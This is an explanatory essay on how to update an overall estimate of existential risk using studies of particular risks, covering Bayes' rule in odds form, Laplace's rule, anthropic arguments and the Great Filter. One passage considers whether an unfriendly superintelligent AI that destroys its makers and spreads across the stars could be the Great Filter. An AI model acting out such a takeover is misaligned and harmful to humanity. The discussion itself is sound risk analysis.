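# How to Update a General Estimate of Existential Risk on Studies of Specific Risks

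## What it means to update a general estimate of existential risk

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or in some other lasting way. Some people estimate the probability of such an event from general considerations, such as how long the species has survived so far, and arrive at one figure for all causes together. Others study a single danger, such as asteroids or nuclear war, and estimate how likely it is to end in catastrophe. Both kinds of estimate concern the same future, so anyone who holds both has to make them consistent. Updating a general estimate means changing it in response to the findings of studies of specific risks.

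Suppose a reader puts the chance of existential catastrophe this century at 5%, all causes included. She then reads a careful study that puts the chance from one cause alone at 10%. She can't keep both estimates, because the total risk can't be smaller than the risk from one cause, but arithmetic alone doesn't determine her new total. If her old 5% consisted of 1 percentage point for this cause and 4 for everything else, and she accepts the 10% outright, her total rises to roughly 14%. If she thinks the study overstates the danger, her new total will be lower.

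Now suppose she had met the study's arguments years earlier and, after weighing them, had given this cause 3 of the 5 percentage points in her estimate. The study then contains little that is new to her. She does learn that a careful person finds the same arguments stronger than she did, which is probably some reason to raise her estimate, but she has no reason to count the arguments twice. Her total might stay close to 5%. How much she should update depends on what she based the 5% on, and we can't tell that from the number alone.

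### The terms

Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, sorts existential catastrophes by their permanent outcome: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, or an inescapable dystopia with civilisation intact. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why a definition based on extinction alone leaves out cases that worry researchers just as much. A nuclear war might leave a small population living at subsistence level and never regaining advanced civilisation. A totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. Climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support without making extinction come any sooner.

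The boundary of what counts as an existential catastrophe is still blurry. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humanity dies out, with about a 1% chance that somebody overthrows it. If "potential" means the best future still possible, the dictatorship hasn't reduced it, which seems wrong. She concludes that potential is best understood as expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. Two researchers who define existential catastrophe differently can publish different estimates even if they agree on all the facts.

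*Total risk* is the probability of an existential catastrophe from any cause within a stated period. *Component risk* is the probability of such a catastrophe from a single named cause in the same period. A *general prior* is an estimate of total risk based on general considerations, before studying particular causes in detail. An *object-level assessment* is an estimate of one component risk based on evidence and arguments about how its cause works.

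It also helps to use "risk" for the probability and "catastrophe" for the event. Michael Aird's *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* (Convergence Analysis) cites a published model in which each pandemic of a certain kind has a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". This figure is presumably the chance of the catastrophe itself. Read literally, it would be the chance that a pandemic creates some danger of extinction, which can't be right, since any global pandemic creates at least a little.

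### Matching the event and the period

The rule that a total can't be smaller than its parts holds only if the figures concern the same event. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the results of a 2022 forecasting tournament in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster, a generalist with a record of accurate short-range predictions, gave 9% and 1%. The AI specialists put a catastrophe from AI at 12% and extinction from AI at 3%. Their 12% is consistent with the experts' 6% for extinction from all causes, because a catastrophe can kill a tenth of humanity without causing extinction.

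Public discussion of AI often mixes up extinction with other catastrophes. People quote a "p(doom)", their best guess at the probability that AI causes some kind of doomsday. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some of them mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Elon Musk has said around 20%, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has said 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome. Nobody can tell from these numbers alone whether the two men disagree, because they may be estimating different outcomes.

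*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a properly matched pair of estimates from a survey in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 10% chance of a catastrophe from AI by 2100 and a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by the same date. Both estimates use the tournament's threshold of a tenth of humanity and assume that AI progresses rapidly by 2030. That assumption has to match too, because the median for AI was 2% if progress was slow. Neither number is an estimate of existential risk as defined above, because humanity could lose a tenth of its people and recover.

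Estimates can be hard to compare because they cover different periods as well as different events. Aird (2020) collected published estimates in a database and converted several to a common period. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of extinction over the next five centuries at 30% or perhaps more, and Willard Wells put it at 0.3% to 0.4% a year. Per century, Leslie's estimate comes to about 7% and Wells's to about 30%, so Wells's is higher even though his original number is much smaller. To convert an annual risk, one first calculates the chance of survival. If the risk is 0.35% every year, humanity's chance of surviving a century is 0.9965 to the power of 100, or about 0.70, which leaves a risk of about 30%. This assumes that the risk stays constant. If someone expects most of the risk to fall in the next few decades, spreading it evenly over a longer period gives the wrong answer.

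Ord dates a catastrophe to its point of no return, which may come long before the worst effects. If warming this century made a collapse in 2300 unavoidable, Ord would include the collapse in this century's total, but an author who counts only deaths this century would leave it out.

Even well-matched figures can overlap. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge advises users of such databases to check how estimates might interact before combining them.

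### Bayes' rule in odds form

Once the quantities match, the reader in the puzzle needs a way to decide how far to move. The standard tool is Bayes' rule, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 5% is 0.05 divided by 0.95, or odds of 1 to 19. Write *H* for the hypothesis, *E* for the evidence, and *P(E | H)* for the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Then

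$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

In words, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the last fraction. That fraction, the *Bayes factor*, is how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, which gives *P(H | E)* = *P(E | H)* × *P(H)* / *P(E)* and the same equation with "not *H*" in place of *H*. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels *P(E)*, so we don't have to estimate the overall probability of the evidence, which is often the hardest quantity to guess.

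Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader puts the probability of an existential catastrophe this century at 5%. A study is about to come out, and its result will be either alarming or reassuring. She thinks an alarming result has a 60% chance of appearing if the catastrophe will happen and a 20% chance if it won't. The result is alarming, so the Bayes factor is 60 divided by 20, or 3. Multiplying her prior odds of 1 to 19 by 3 gives odds of 3 to 19, so her new probability is 3/22, or about 13.6%.

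If the result had been reassuring, the factor would have been 40 divided by 80, or one half, and the odds would have gone from 1 to 19 to 1 to 38, a probability of about 2.6%. By her own estimates, the alarming result had a 22% chance of appearing and the reassuring one 78%. Averaging 13.6% and 2.6% with those weights gives 5%, her original estimate. The weighted average always equals the original estimate, so a person who is sure beforehand that a study will raise her estimate should already have raised it.

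If she reads the same study again next year, she already knows its contents, so their probability is 1 whether or not *H* is true. The Bayes factor is therefore 1, and her odds stay the same. Reading a different study does multiply her odds again, but she has to judge its Bayes factor given what she learned from the first. If both studies relied on the same data, she already has most of the evidence that the second could have provided.

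The rule can't supply the prior of 5%. Rowe and Beard (2018) point out in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* that someone with no existing information has nothing to update, and must get a first probability by other means. In most sciences the choice of prior hardly matters, because enough data accumulate to bring people with different priors close together. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024) note in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* that evidence about existential risk is too sparse for that, so the prior matters far more than usual. A Bayes factor of 3 took the reader from 5% to 13.6%, but it would take someone who started at 0.1% to only about 0.3%.

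### Inside view and outside view

Forecasters distinguish two ways of estimating a probability. Someone who takes the *outside view* asks how often the outcome occurred in a reference class, a set of similar past cases. Someone who takes the *inside view* reasons from the particulars of the case, considering what would have to happen and what might stop it. Zach Freitas-Groff notes in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* that, on some accounts, reference classes are the best starting point for a forecast, even though they often feel unintuitive. They are hard to apply to his own subject, AI that surpasses humans in all areas, because it has no real precedent and the estimate depends on which imperfect analogies the forecaster accepts.

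One person can use both the inside and outside views on a single question. In *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks*, Michael Dickens (2020) argues that the worst dangers may be ones nobody has thought of yet. From the inside view, he finds his core argument compelling, but he is no more than 50% confident that it is correct because the considerations are complicated. He later uses the outside view to respond to the objection that people have already discovered all the important risks, arguing that they kept discovering new ones throughout the past century and so probably haven't finished.

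General priors often go with the outside view, and object-level assessments with the inside view, but not always. For example, an astronomer who estimates the danger from asteroids by counting past impacts is making an object-level assessment from the outside view.

### The exchange of July 2020

In his essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dickens observed that hardly any authors had estimated the risk from unknown causes. Matthew van der Merwe disagreed in the comments. Writers on the Doomsday Argument, which infers how long humanity is likely to last from our place in the order of human births, mostly estimate the chance of extinction without reference to any specific cause, so their figures already include unknown causes. He added that much of this writing came before anyone had a well-developed case for specific risks, and that it seems to have prompted Leslie, and then the philosopher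 Nick Bostrom, to start taking such risks seriously.

Pablo Stafforini replied on 24 July. He agreed that whatever remains of an estimate derived from the Doomsday Argument after subtracting the known risks must belong to the unknown ones. He added, in parentheses, that assessments of specific risks may lead people to update such general estimates.

Stafforini's parenthetical remark matters because it allows the general estimate itself to go up. If a general estimate of 20% assigns 12 percentage points to known causes and 8 to unknown ones, a new study might add 5 points to one of the known causes. Someone who treats the 20% as fixed must then cut the unknown causes from 8 points to 3, although the study had nothing to do with them.

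Dickens answered that he found anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from our position as observers, "pretty suspect". He had the same doubts about choosing priors in general. He had the impression that most people think the Doomsday Argument is wrong but haven't figured out why.

Later that day Stafforini complained about influence in the opposite direction. The Doomsday Argument is one of several general arguments that might move an estimate of existential risk beyond what object-level analysis suggests. He was puzzled that these arguments did not seem to influence many of the most cited estimates, such as Ord's total of about one in six for the next hundred years. He wanted the estimators to say whether they thought the arguments were clearly flawed or ignored them because they did not know what to think of them.

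The Doomsday Argument and its relatives can reasonably inform a prior, despite their weaknesses. Beard and colleagues take this view even though they rate such arguments very low for rigour, for handling uncertainty and for practical usefulness. A person who leaves them out still starts from some prior, usually an unstated one. There is a hint of this in the 2022 tournament, where participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons. That would be odd if each estimate came purely from studying that particular cause. A general sense of how dangerous the world is may have influenced all of them.

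To update a general estimate of existential risk, a forecaster first sets a prior for the total risk and records what evidence it already includes. The forecaster then assesses how strong the evidence from a study of a specific risk is, how far it moves the estimate of that risk, and how that change affects the total. Finally, the forecaster checks that no evidence has been counted twice and, if the total still disagrees with the sum of its parts, reconciles them.

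## Setting the general prior and recording what it contains

A forecaster can get a general prior for existential risk from humanity's survival so far, from the Doomsday Argument, from the apparent absence of other civilisations, or from a survey of experts. The results range from a small fraction of 1% to well over 90%. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the evidence each method uses, so the forecaster needs to record that evidence along with the number.

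### Laplace's rule

*Homo sapiens* has survived for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for turning a record like this into a probability. Ord presented the rule at a seminar of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford as a simple way to set a prior for events that have never happened.

The rule assumes that extinction has the same chance *p* in every century and that nobody knows what *p* is. Beforehand, it treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The chance of surviving *n* centuries in a row is (1 − *p*) to the power of *n*, so a long record of survival counts heavily against high values of *p* and hardly at all against very low ones. After the update, the probability density of *p* is proportional to that chance, and a factor of *n* + 1 makes it add up to 1. The probability of extinction in the next century is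 the average of *p* under the new density:

$$\int_0^1 p\,(n+1)(1-p)^n\,dp=\frac{1}{n+2}$$

With *n* = 2,000, this gives 1 in 2,002, or about 0.05%.

Instead of the flat prior, some forecasters prefer one named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys. It is proportional to 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)), which puts more weight near 0 and near 1 than in the middle. The same calculation then gives 1/(2*n* + 2), or 1 in 4,002. Humanity had a 1 in 2,001 chance of lasting 2,000 centuries under the flat prior and about a 1 in 79 chance under Jeffreys's. Survival therefore favours Jeffreys's prior by a Bayes factor of about 25, though survival was unlikely under both. A prior with even more weight near zero would fit the record better still and would give a lower risk, but we can't determine from the record how much weight to put there.

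The starting date matters more than the choice between Laplace and Jeffreys. If we begin with the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 20,002 chance of extinction in the next century. If we begin in 1945, because nuclear weapons changed the situation, we have only 81 years of survival, and applying the rule year by year gives a chance of 100/182, or 55%. Nobody should believe that number, which is so high because 81 years of survival is weak evidence about the next hundred, so the result comes almost entirely from the flat prior.

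One could count lives instead of centuries, on the grounds that people cause most of the dangers that now worry researchers. If about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive today, Laplace's rule gives this population roughly a 1 in 20 chance of seeing an existential catastrophe, and Jeffreys's prior gives 1 in 40. Those figures are a hundred times higher than those from counting centuries. But a forecaster who counts lives assumes that the danger grows with the number of people, which may be sensible for engineered pandemics but makes no sense for asteroids.

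It's also important to apply the rule only once, to extinction from any cause. Someone who applies it separately to ten causes will give each a probability of 1 in 2,002, which makes the total risk ten times as high without any new evidence.

Laplace's 0.05% is based only on the length of humanity's record and the assumption that the risk is constant, so a forecaster who starts from it hasn't yet used any knowledge of nuclear weapons, engineered viruses or AI.

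### The bound on natural extinction

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use the same record more cautiously. They don't choose a prior. They ask which yearly rates of extinction from natural causes are compatible with humanity's having lasted this long. If the rate is a constant μ, the chance of surviving *t* years is *e* to the power of −μ*t*. They look for the rate at which that chance falls to one in a million:

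$$e^{-200{,}000\,\mu}=10^{-6}\quad\Rightarrow\quad \mu\approx 6.9\times10^{-5}$$

That is about 1 in 14,000 a year, or 0.7% a century. Survival would have been almost certain at a rate close to zero, so it supports such a rate over this rate by a Bayes factor of about a million. If we require a Bayes factor of only ten, the bound falls to 1 in 87,000 a year, or about 0.1% a century. Starting from the origin of *Homo* lowers that bound tenfold, to 1 in 870,000 a year.

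A Bayes factor yields a probability only when combined with a prior. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, notes that someone whose prior strongly favoured high rates could still end up believing in a rate above the bound. But such a prior would be hard to defend, given the other evidence that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected. Fossil estimates put the mammal extinction rate at no more than about 1.8 per million species a year, far below the bound. The median hominin species survived for about 970,000 years, after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across hit the Earth about once every 6 million years, and mass extinctions have occurred about once every 30 million.

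Among natural risks, only supervolcanic eruptions are frequent enough to come close to conflicting with the bounds. By one recent estimate, eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen once every 17,000 years. That rate is slightly below the bound of 1 in 14,000 per year but about five times the tighter bound of 1 in 87,000, so the tighter bound would fail if every such eruption killed everyone. Clearly, not every one does, since the largest eruption of the past 2 million years took place 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found communities in South Africa that thrived both before and after it. The natural risk may well be lower now than it was for our ancestors, because people live almost everywhere. *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually all of them across a wide range of environments.

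The bound covers only risks that have stayed constant or declined over human history. Humans survived 200,000 years without nuclear weapons, so that survival is no evidence about the risk of nuclear war. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite John F. Kennedy's guess that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was between one in three and one in two. If only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk of extinction from nuclear war in 1962 was more than four times their most conservative bound for all natural causes together.

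The bound still helps with natural dangers that modern life makes worse. Someone might claim that a naturally occurring disease now has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, because air travel spreads it. The claim may be right, but whoever makes it has to explain how modern conditions raised the natural risk at least 14-fold.

Humanity's long track record lets us lower our first impressions of old risks, but not of new ones. In an interview that Dickens quotes in *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks*, Ord observed that an asteroid strike seems a very plausible way to go extinct until one takes into account 2,000 centuries without a fatal one. Dickens considers whether new risks look larger only because nobody has had the chance to revise them downward. He rejects this explanation because he thinks most of human history is a poor reference class for a civilisation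 with today's technology. He's probably right that the old record can't bring the new estimates down, but the explanation is still a good reason to distrust first impressions, and a longer record could eventually test it. One commenter on his essay suggests that if humanity develops advanced AI, nanotechnology and biotechnology and then goes several decades without a catastrophe, people in 2070 should lower their estimates for such technologies in general.

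### The dispute over survivorship

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that the deadliest kinds of event look rarer in the historical record than they are, because only survivors can study the past. In their example, a giant eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Of the histories in which people survive, 0.05/(0.5 + 0.05), or 1/11, contain an eruption. Survivors who took this as the true chance would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. For events that would certainly kill everyone, the factor becomes infinite, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should put no confidence in estimates based on history.

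Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to measure the problem. They assumed that early humans had to pass a further step, such as language or science, before they could study their own past, and they looked only at histories in which humans passed it. If the step happens by chance at a constant rate, the bounds change by less than a factor of two, however slow the step is. If extinction rates were very high, a species that reached science would usually have done so quickly, and its scientists would find a short history, unlike the long one we find.

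The bound fails only if developing science takes a roughly fixed time of nearly 200,000 years, so that no species could have done it early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

Thomas goes further and argues that the record needs no correction. He imagines a Martian whose existence doesn't depend on anything that happens on Earth. She studies our geological record, sees that humanity survived, and takes this as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. What we should believe depends on the evidence we have, and we have the same evidence as the Martian. We should therefore accept her estimate, even though we couldn't have observed our own extinction.

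The factor of 5.5 is wrong because it leaves out the evidence from survival itself. Suppose there were 22 periods with two eruptions and no extinction, and the chance of surviving each eruption is still 10%. We can compare two hypotheses about the chance of an eruption in each period, 1/11 and 1/2. Survival alone favours 1/11 by about 79,000 to 1, because frequent eruptions would almost certainly have killed everyone. Once we know that humanity survived, finding only two eruptions favours 1/2 by about 15 to 1, because the survivors of a dangerous world will usually have had unusually few. Ćirković and colleagues noticed this second effect. Together, the two pieces of evidence favour 1/11 by about 5,000 to 1. We get exactly the same answer if we ignore survival and count two eruptions in 22 periods.

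Thomas makes the same correction to the models of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who took it as given that humans became able to study their past and asked what the length of the record adds. But humans had to survive long enough to gain that ability, which is evidence of a low extinction rate. When Thomas includes this evidence, he recovers the original bound unchanged.

Thomas's argument rests on a contested view about how to match beliefs to known chances, and the Global Priorities Institute's *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024) still lists survivorship bias as an open question. Thomas seems to have the better case. The dispute matters little for setting a prior, though, because the correction for this bias is modest on any reasonably flexible model of how humans came to do science.

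### The Doomsday Argument

The Doomsday Argument starts from our place in the order of human births. The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed its best-known version, which relies on the *self-sampling assumption*. Under this assumption, you should reason as if you were a random draw from all past, present and future observers.

Suppose that about 100 billion people were born before you, and that the total number of people who ever live will be 200 billion if humanity ends early and 200 trillion if it lasts. Under self-sampling, your chance of having your exact birth rank is 1 in 200 billion in the first case and 1 in 200 trillion in the second, so your rank favours an early end by a Bayes factor of 1,000. If you had put the probability of an early end at 5%, based on everything you know about wars, diseases and asteroids, this update would raise your odds from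 1:19 to 1,000:19, a probability of about 98%.

The argument multiplied the odds of the 5% estimate you already had, so it can't serve as a freestanding prior. If you had started from Laplace's 1 in 2,002, you would have ended at about 33%. The factor of 1,000 also depends on a guess about the future. If a surviving humanity would produce only ten times as many people in total, the factor is 10, and 5% becomes about 34%.

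Anyone updating a Doomsday estimate on a study of a specific risk should revise the 5%, since the study bears on that number, and then apply the factor again. If the study triples the odds of an early end, the result rises from 98% to about 99.4%.

It's also easy to divide such an estimate wrongly among causes. Suppose the original 5% consisted of 4 points for known causes and 1 for unknown ones. Birth rank raises the odds of each cause relative to survival by the same factor, so the 98% divides in the same proportion, into about 78 points for known causes and 20 for unknown ones. Subtracting the original 4 points from 98% would leave 94 for unknown causes, which is far too high.

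The astrophysicist Richard Gott's version assumes that we are observing humanity at a random moment in its total lifespan. Since humanity has survived for about 200,000 years, the chance of its ending within the next century is then 100 divided by 200,100, or 1 in 2,001. This is almost exactly Laplace's answer because Gott's formula uses the same record of survival, even though it appears to do without an empirical estimate. Self-sampling gives the same formula if we start by assigning equal probability to every order of magnitude of humanity's lifespan. A forecaster who treats Laplace's rule and Gott's formula as separate reasons for a low estimate is therefore counting the same 200,000 years twice.

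Many people who reject the Carter–Leslie argument rely on the *self-indication assumption*. Katja Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, explains it as the rule that you should treat your own existence as evidence and consider a possible world more likely the more observers it contains. In the example, the long future contains 1,000 times as many people, so your existence lowers the odds of an early end from 1:19 to 1:19,000. Learning your birth rank multiplies the odds by 1,000, which brings them back to 1:19. The two effects always cancel, leaving you with the 5% you started from.

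Self-indication has an implication that most people find absurd. Nick Bostrom describes a "presumptuous philosopher" who tells physicists not to bother testing two theories of the universe, because the one with a trillion times as many observers is almost certainly true. Thomas avoids the Doomsday shift without self-indication. He says that if an event has a known chance of 5%, you should give it a probability of 5% once you know who you are, and you needn't worry about what you would have believed if you had no idea which person you were.

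In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen (2019) finds a crucial flaw in the Carter–Leslie argument but shows that a related argument avoids it. This argument starts from the premise that we seem unlikely to be among the most important people who will ever exist. If humanity has a long future, we would be among them, because we live at an apparently critical time. We should therefore become more confident that humanity won't have a long future. Mogensen thinks we can still resist this conclusion. William MacAskill has also used self-sampling to set a very low prior on the claim that ours is the most influential century.

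A forecaster who is unsure whether the Doomsday Argument is sound can give it some weight without accepting it. If she thinks it has a 10% chance of being sound, a rough average is 10% of 98% plus 90% of her empirical estimate of 5%, or about 14%. That is nearly three times the empirical estimate, so she should record the two parts separately, because evidence about pandemics can change the 5% but only a philosophical argument should change the 10%.

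### The Great Filter

The universe contains a vast number of planets, yet we see no civilisation spreading among the stars. The economist Robin Hanson infers from this that something prevents almost all lifeless matter from developing into expanding, lasting life, and he calls it the Great Filter. The hardest step may be behind us, perhaps because life hardly ever begins, or it may be ahead of us, if civilisations regularly destroy themselves soon after they invent powerful technology. If it is ahead of us, our own prospects are poor.

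Self-indication, which cancels the Doomsday shift, makes the Great Filter more worrying. For example, two universes might each have a million suitable planets, of which exactly one produces an expanding civilisation. If the filter is early in the first universe, only one planet there reaches our stage, and if it is late in the second, all million reach it and all but one then fail. Self-indication favours the late filter by a million to one, because the second universe contains a million times as many civilisations at our stage. Grace concludes by similar reasoning that the filter is much more likely to be ahead of us than behind us.

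Rejecting self-indication may not help much. *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric* (2015) reproduces the abstract of Grace's thesis, which compares three rival principles of anthropic reasoning. Two of them reliably imply that people have underestimated the risk of extinction, while self-sampling gives different results for some parameters. At most one of the three principles is correct. A forecaster who uses self-indication to reject the Doomsday Argument should at least accept what it implies here too.

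Unlike the Doomsday Argument, the Great Filter bears on some causes and not on others. Hanson remarked in passing that the disaster ahead can't be an unfriendly superintelligent AI, because such an AI would be visible. Grace discussed the point at length, and Lewis (2015) spells it out in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*. An AI that destroyed its makers and then used all available resources for itself would spread across the stars. If this happened to most civilisations, we would expect to see their AIs, or to have been wiped out by one. So the more confident we are that the filter lies ahead, the less likely it is that misaligned AI is the main danger.

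In the comments on Dickens's essay, Stafforini argues that, to the extent that someone's estimate of existential risk depends on the Great Filter, they should shift probability from AI to causes that could plausibly be the filter.

Suppose, for example, that a forecaster gives a 4% probability to civilisations like ours usually destroying themselves quietly, 6% to their usually falling to an AI that then expands, and 90% to their usually surviving and expanding. She expects humanity to share whatever fate is usual. Suppose also that an empty sky is three times as likely if civilisations usually destroy themselves quietly as in either of the other cases. When she updates on the empty sky, the weights of 4, 6 and 90 become 12, 6 and 90, or 11%, 5.6% and 83% of the new total. Her estimate of total risk rises from 10% to nearly 17%, but her estimate of the risk from AI falls slightly, and AI's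 share of the total risk falls from 60% to a third.

None of this shows that AI is safe. Lewis allows that intelligent life might be so rare that the filter is entirely behind us, while any civilisation that does arise has only a 1 in 10 chance of surviving the development of AI. In that case we would expect an empty sky anyway, and direct arguments about AI would be no weaker for it. There is also disagreement about whether AI could be the filter, a possibility that *Could AI be the Great Filter?* (Bailey, 2023) considers. To be the filter, the AI would have to destroy its makers and then fail to spread, perhaps because it couldn't maintain itself or had no goal that required more resources. This is possible, but Hanson and Lewis had a different kind of AI in mind.

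### Survey totals

The easiest way to get a general prior is to take somebody else's estimate of the total risk, such as the median expert's 6% for extinction by 2100 in the 2022 forecasting tournament, or Ord's one in six. These figures may well be better than anything from Laplace's rule, because the people who made them knew about nuclear weapons and AI. But that knowledge also makes it a problem to call them priors, since they mostly result from studying particular risks.

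Ord's estimates show this. He gives unaligned AI 1 in 10, engineered pandemics 1 in 30, and nuclear war and climate change 1 in 1,000 each, all based on arguments about the specific danger. His figure for asteroids and comets, 1 in 1,000,000, draws on the long record of survival, so it isn't independent of the bound he helped calculate. The only large estimates that don't concern a named danger are 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks from human activity and 1 in 50 for other risks from human activity. Even the estimate for unforeseen risks includes an assumption about policy. According to Dickens, Ord said he would have put it higher if he didn't expect humanity to protect itself better by the time those risks arrive.

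Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong made a similar list in 2015, which Dickens also reproduces. They gave unknown consequences 0.1%, synthic biology and nanotechnology 0.01% each, and AI a range from 0 to 10%. They gave no estimate for three other categories. Their total over the next hundred years therefore ranges from about 0.13% to about 10%, depending almost entirely on how large the risk from AI is.

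A forecaster can start from a survey total if she notes when the respondents answered and what they probably knew. If she adopts Ord's one in six, his chapter on engineered pandemics gives her no new reason to raise it, but an experiment published after his book might. She should also keep any breakdown by cause, since the total alone doesn't show which part a new study should change.

The table lists the main priors with what each of them already contains.

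| Source of the prior | What it yields | Evidence and assumptions already in it |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, counting centuries | 1 in 2,002 for the next century | 2,000 centuries of survival; constant risk; flat prior |
| Jeffreys's prior, counting centuries | 1 in 4,002 for the next century | The same record; more weight on very low and very high risks |
| Laplace's rule, counting lives | About 1 in 20 for the people now alive | Survival so far; risk that grows with population |
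| Bound by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues | Almost certainly below 0.7% a century, probably below 0.1% | Survival so far; natural causes only |
| Doomsday Argument (Carter and Leslie) | A multiplier: 5% becomes 98% if the long future has 1,000 times as many people | An empirical estimate of the risk; birth rank; self-sampling; a guess at future population |
| Gott's formula | 1 in 2,001 for the next century | The same record as Laplace's rule |
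| Great Filter | A multiplier, for causes that leave no expanding successor | An empty sky; the assumption that other civilisations resemble ours |
| Survey and expert totals | 6% for extinction by 2100 (tournament experts); 1 in 6 for existential catastrophe in a hundred years (Ord) | Object-level arguments about each known risk; survival so far; expected efforts to reduce risk |

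## Turning a study of one risk into evidence

Authors who study a single risk usually publish a final probability rather than a Bayes factor. That probability combines the evidence they found with what they already believed. In *The Precipice*, for example, Ord started from a first impression of each danger and then adjusted it to the scientific evidence, so his published figures contain both. A reader who adopts such a figure outright replaces her own prior with the author's. To update properly, she first has to remove the author's prior from the figure.

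### Dividing out the author's prior

Suppose an author put the chance of catastrophe from some cause at 2% before he studied it and at 10% afterwards. Dividing his new odds by his old ones gives the Bayes factor of everything he learned in between:

$$\frac{10/90}{2/98}\approx 5.4$$

A reader who started at 1% multiplies her odds of 1 to 99 by 5.4, which brings her to about 5.2%. If she had started at 5%, she would go to about 22%, more than twice the author's figure. This is because she would have started out more worried than he was and then received the same alarming evidence.

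A reader can't tell from the final 10% alone whether to raise or lower her own estimate. If the author had started at 30% and found mostly reassuring evidence, the factor would be about 0.26, and a reader at 5% should drop to 1.3%.

Averaging the two estimates, as many people would, can go wrong. *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs* gives an example. Jane and James both think there is a 20% chance that a coin is biased, in which case it lands heads 75% of the time. Each flips it five times in private. Jane ends up 65% confident that it is biased and James 39%, so their average is 52%. But Jane must have seen five heads and James four, and nine heads in ten flips make it 83% likely that the coin is biased. They could have reached 83% by sharing their Bayes factors, which are about 7.5 for Jane and about 2.5 for James. Multiplying these gives about 19, which changes the prior odds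 of 1 to 4 into 19 to 4.

Averaging also makes the result depend on the order of reading. Someone who starts at 1% and averages in a report of 10% and then one of 50% ends at about 28%, but in the reverse order she ends at about 18%. In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025) require that order not matter, and use this to argue for multiplying opinions rather than averaging them.

Sometimes a reader should adopt a study's figure as it stands. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) describes two people who share all their information and agree on a probability. One then collects more evidence while the other learns nothing new. The second person should accept the researcher's new figure, because dividing out the researcher's prior and multiplying in her own, which is the same, leaves the figure unchanged. She should not simply adopt the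 shared figure of two researchers who work separately. If all three people start at 70% and both researchers arrive at 80%, she should go to 87%, since each researcher has evidence that the other lacks.

Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, prove that dividing out a known prior gives exactly the same result as seeing the author's evidence if two conditions hold. The author's evidence must be independent of the reader's given each hypothesis, and the author and reader must agree on how likely the author's evidence is under each hypothesis. The proof covers hypotheses about chances, such as the bias of a coin, but not single chance events, such as the next toss.

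This restriction can matter for catastrophes. Suppose the author and the reader agree that a new technology either has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe or is harmless. The author's original estimate of 2% then implies that he thought the technology had a 10% chance of being dangerous, and his later estimate of 10% implies a 50% chance. The odds that it is dangerous rose from 1:9 to 1:1, a factor of 9. A reader who started at 5% gave the dangerous hypothesis 25%, so her odds on it rise from 1:3 to 3:1. Her new estimate of the catastrophe is 75% of 20%, or 15%. The simpler calculation gave her 22%, which can't be right, because even a technology that is certainly dangerous has only a 20% chance of causing the catastrophe. For a reader who started at 1%, this method gives 6.4% and the simpler one gives 5.2%, a small difference considering how rough the inputs are.

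The condition about agreement fails more often, because people can understand an argument equally well and still disagree about its strength. The factor of 5.4 is the author's own judgement of how strong his evidence is. Easwaran and colleagues suggest raising a less trusted source's contribution to a power below 1 to give it less weight, though nobody has a good rule for choosing the power. With a power of one half, the factor of 5.4 shrinks to 2.3, and the reader's estimate rises from 1% to 2.3% instead of 5.2%.

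### When the author's prior is unknown

Authors rarely write down what they believed before they began a study, but Pettigrew and Weisberg mention some ways to deal with this. An author may describe how his opinion shifted, even if he can't explain all the reasons, or his field may have a conventional starting point. A reader may also have reason to think the author's prior was close to her own, in which case she can adopt his estimate.

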